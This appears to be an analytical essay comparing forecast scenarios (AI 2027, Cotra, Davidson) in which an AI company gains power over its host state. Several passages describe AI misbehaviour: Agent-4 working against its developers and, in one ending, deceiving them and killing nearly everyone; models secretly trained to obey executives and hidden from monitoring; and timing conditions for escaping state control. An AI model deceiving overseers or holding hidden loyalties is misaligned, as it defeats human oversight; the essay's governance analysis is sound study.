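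OpenBrain also depends heavily on outside funding. In 2026 it earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on compute, or 88 cents of revenue for every dollar of compute. In reality, Anthropic earned about $1.70 per dollar of compute in the third quarter of that year. Its revenue for the year must also have passed $35 billion during October, so the forecast underestimated how well a leading company could fund itself.

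### Who finds out, and when

OpenBrain hides Agent-2 from the public and most of its own staff, but its secrecy fails first against China, the competitor it most wants to keep out. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and so do several Chinese spies, some of whom cooperate only under pressure. In February 2027, China steals the model in less than two hours. One spy keeps passing research secrets to Beijing until the government starts wiretapping employees in August.

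In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells its own government about Agent-2 almost at once, presenting it to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense in February. It does so because the executive branch is the only body that could still stop it, and might find out anyway. Congress and the courts are too slow or too poorly informed. The White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps holding back its competitors. Britain learns nothing. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to British testers before deployment, but it counted only public release as deployment.

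The public finds out in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its developers. By then, OpenBrain has for nine months kept models stronger than any on sale. The leak is about safety rather than the company's power, but it also reveals the model's other abilities, and Congress issues subpoenas.

### Who permits the robot factories

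The government's involvement grows in steps. In late 2026 the Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain. After the theft in February, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. The President considers nationalising the company but holds off after technology executives advise against it. By May the contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance. After the October leak, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to manage the project. The government also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

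All this happens before the robot economy begins. In the racing ending, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where they waive the usual rules for new factories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories under its instructions. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière, who start from today's factories, thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible only by the end of 2030. OpenBrain reaches that scale sooner because superintelligent AI directs the work and the government has removed obstacles that would normally slow it.

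The state helps even more in the slowdown ending. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national security, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. It then starts converting a tenth of the country's car factories to make robots, enough for about 100,000 a month, and the Pentagon gets priority access to the robots.

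OpenBrain thus keeps its lead, its capital and its factories by giving up its independence. It does not outgrow its host state in either ending. In one, its AI deceives both the company and the government and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, a committee of technology executives and officials, including the President, controls the AI. The executives gain a large share of the state's power but have to exercise it with the state.

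In this story, officials who might otherwise halt OpenBrain's project worry that a pause would give China the lead, because the company's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind in the autumn of 2027. A close foreign rival therefore protects the company from its own government, but also means the company is never far ahead. If the rival fell a year behind, the government would have less reason to tolerate the risk.

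### How the authors have revised the sequence

In February 2026 the scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If the whole story slowed by that factor, Agent-2 would arrive around December 2027 instead of January 2027, and the nine months in which OpenBrain keeps its best models from the public would become 14. This conversion is rough because the grading covers a period before AI does the research, and the story speeds up after that.

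When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months would become almost four years, and OpenBrain's domestic rivals, which start 3 to 9 months behind, would have much longer to catch up.

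In another 2026 post, however, AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing about tenfold a year even after it passed $10 billion, and that Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Slower technical progress and faster sales change the balance in the scenario, because a company with more customers can more easily afford to hold back one model but may have to do so for longer.

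In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a course of action, whereas the earlier scenario only made a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement between the major powers, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly under verification. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Such a rule would eliminate the secret period, since outsiders would know about Agent-2 in January. Spreading the final stage over about a decade would also prevent any company from turning a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. Its authors told Axios that they did not expect their audience to listen.

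### Cotra's company, which skips the factories

Cotra, an AI researcher, also starts with a leader only a few months ahead when the feedback loop begins. At Agent-4's pace of 50 times the normal speed, a two-month lead would equal 100 months, or more than eight years, of ordinary progress in algorithms. The real gap would be smaller if the leader reached the limits of its current methods, as OpenBrain is about to do, or ran short of compute for experiments.

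In the more secretive of her two versions, the company keeps its best AI from everyone and uses it to develop weapons. This removes two demanding conditions. The company needs only enough money to keep its existing chips running until the work is done, not the revenue of a giant business. It also doesn't need to match a country's factories, so the 6.6 doublings Davidson's company would need to reach the US capital stock no longer matter.

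The other conditions become harder to meet. The lead must be large, because the company has to overcome armed forces that already exist instead of outproducing them over several years. Speed also matters more, because a rival that catches up could sell the government an equally good defence. The company must also keep its secret from the state, which OpenBrain judged too risky. Anthropic would have found this difficult in 2026 because of California's reporting rules and the number of employees who could talk.

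The company would also have to build the weapon and check that it works, since a design alone threatens nobody. AI speeds up testing less than it speeds up design. The company would need premises, materials and either trusted staff or capable robots. American manufacturers of military equipment must register with the State Department, so any established contractors it used would be firms the government already watches. The site could be far smaller than Colossus 2, and perhaps easy to overlook, but each supplier and worker would add to the risk of a leak.

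The company must also reveal its secret weapon at the right moment, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot make a government back down. If the company reveals it too early, the state can still cut off its power or arrest its managers. If it waits too long, a rival may catch up or an employee may go to the press, as someone at OpenBrain did.

Cotra's other version, in which the police and the military come to depend on the company's AI, involves fewer conflicts among the conditions. In her words, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." The company can sell openly, raise money and build with official support, and it has to hide only whom the AI obeys. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this hidden obedience a secret loyalty. A few executives could train a model to serve them and to pass that loyalty on to its successors, while customers and officials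 learned to trust it. Nobody attempts this in their slowdown ending, partly because the models reason in plain English that other people can read.

### What Cotra's two remedies would do

One of her remedies would require companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals could then buy the model and distil it within weeks. The company would gain revenue, but each sale would reduce the lead that internal use was supposed to build.

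The rule would be hard to write. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so a regulator would have to decide how old a version the company could sell and still comply. A company could also avoid selling by setting a price that nobody would pay, or by claiming that its own research left no spare computing capacity. The rule would also conflict with safety, because Anthropic would have had to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, including attackers, or stop using it, even to repair software.

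She also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training a model to do otherwise. A company that relied on automated labour would then find it harder to carry out plans for coercion. If its AI refused to help build illegal weapons, the company would need human experts, who would be slower and more likely to report the work. Otherwise it would have to train a model that would break the law, and hide the training from its own monitoring systems as well as from the state.

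A company can still lawfully earn a great deal of money, buy robots and, in most places, keep quiet about what its models can do. Both remedies also need a third party to check compliance, and checking obedience to the law may be much harder than checking sales. In *AI 2027*, the developers cannot tell whether a model has absorbed its rules or only learned to appear as if it had. An outside inspector would face the same problem with less access.

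Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level of capability. She worries that a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, and she doubts anyone could engineer such a balance precisely. Plan A tries to avoid the first problem by slowing all the companies down together. That requires an international agreement, whereas one government could impose her two remedies alone.

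### An argument about speed and coalitions

In August 2026 a dispute between an investor and Anthropic prompted a broader argument about timing. Gavin Baker, whose fund has a stake in Safe Superintelligence, said on the All-In podcast that several people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called this "completely false". Baker thanked him for the correction and added that the larger issue was how many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it.

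Baker had also argued that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely. Amodei called this a "false choice". He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the technology itself, because more compute yields much better models. He said freely downloadable models help somewhat but shift the advantage towards whoever has the most chips. He prefers rules that slow the leading companies and leave smaller ones free to catch up, citing California's SB 53, which exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. That exemption helps small challengers but makes little difference among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all far above the limit.

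The alleged remark is poor evidence of what Amodei believes, because it reached Baker second-hand and a colleague of Amodei's denied it. The rumour could still affect events, since competitors and officials who expect a company to seek total dominance may work against it, whether or not it has such a plan.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a forum post from that month, asks when they would succeed. It compares a company's power, and the speed at which it gains more, with its opponents' combined power and their readiness to unite. The company escapes control if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power before the others can recognise the threat, coordinate and act:

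T(company) < T(recognise) + T(coordinate) + T(act).

Suppose the company needs 12 months, while its opponents need four months to recognise the threat, four to coordinate and three to act. They stop it with a month to spare. If secrecy delayed recognition by three months, they would need 14 months, and the company would win as long as secrecy slowed it by less than two months. Secrecy therefore helps only if it delays the opponents by more than it delays the company, including any delay from lost sales and investment.

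The post's historical examples are Napoleon, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which all expanded quickly until their enemies had time to form coalitions. The United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side despite their hostility to each other. But coalitions can fail even when they have plenty of time. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The threat had been obvious to them, and they had formed several alliances against Qin over the previous century, but they could not stay united.

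A host state may need almost no time to coordinate a response to a company. A single cabinet secretary restricted Anthropic's models three days after a release. A company might have years before foreign governments and competitors agreed on a response, but only days or weeks before its own government acted. Its own government may still not act, because officials may not recognise the threat or may need the company's products too much. The post makes the second point when it attributes Anthropic's survival in its disputes with the government largely to technology that is hard to do without.

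It also cites Anthropic's rapid growth as an early sign of escape. The run rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every two months. The post suggests that a company earning $10 billion in 2025 might earn tens of trillions within four years. To reach $20 trillion by then, it would have to double every 4.4 months. From May to October 2026, however, Anthropic's run rate was growing too slowly to double within six months. At that pace it would reach $20 trillion only around the end of 2030.

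Revenue is also one of two warning signs the post recommends watching, along with each country's share of AI compute. Both would help detect a company like the one Davidson describes, which grows by buying and building. They would be little help in detecting the company Cotra describes, which could stop selling its best model and keep the same chips.

Readers of the post also suggested that, although large organisations usually become harder to manage as they grow, copies of one AI might cooperate with each other much better than with a competitor's systems. The largest company would then gain from its size, while a coalition would have to make several companies' AI systems work together. The author agreed, and also accepted that a faster transition makes a company more likely than a government to end up dominant. But if OpenAI and Anthropic stay level, the author expects power to go to groups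 within the US government together with a few developers.

### When each condition has to hold

Of the three scenarios, only Davidson's includes a calculation of how long the company needs. Cotra gives no duration, so the entries for her secret version are based on the steps she describes.

| Condition | Forethought's model | OpenBrain in 2027 | Cotra's secret version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | From the automation of AI research until the company owns over half the world's capital: nine months in the example, 8.6 years at one doubling a year | Throughout 2027; months over American rivals, two months over China by autumn | From the automation of AI research until the weapons work |
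| Concealment | Not needed at first, since demonstrations attract the money | From the public for nine months; from the government hardly at all | From everyone, until the company makes its threat |
| Income | Enough to support the early purchases | Throughout, from weaker models | Enough to run existing chips |
| Outside compute and capital | Heaviest at the start, until the company can make its own inputs | Throughout | Mostly beforehand, though the electricity must stay on |
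| Automated labour and plant | The whole period of growth | From 2028, after the government has joined the management | A small amount, near the end |
| No effective intervention | Until the company has outgrown the state | The company gives this up by October 2027 | Until the weapons work |

Ordering the conditions shortens the conflict between secrecy and revenue but does not remove it. Anthropic's cash would cover its existing commitments for about two and a half years, so a company that sold nothing could live on its savings for the months Cotra has in mind. If progress ran at a fifth of the speed in OpenBrain's story, though, a nine-month project would take 45 months, and the money would run out before it finished. OpenBrain avoids this by selling weaker models throughout, which helps it more than any change in the order of events.

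Scaling conflicts with independence whatever order the conditions are met in. Davidson's company depends on its suppliers most at the beginning, when it is also easiest to stop. Cotra's company can sign its contracts before it has anything to hide, but someone else may still own its data centre or supply its electricity just before its weapons are ready. OpenBrain resolves the conflict by accepting the government as a partner, and nothing in either ending suggests that it could later regain its independence.

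Timing best resolves the conflict between automated labour and secrecy. OpenBrain's secret becomes public in October 2027 and the robot factories start the following year, so it never has to hide a factory. The company in Cotra's scenario still has something to hide, but on a much smaller scale and for a shorter time. OpenBrain's solution means it needs permission for every large site, which it gets because the government already helps to run the company.
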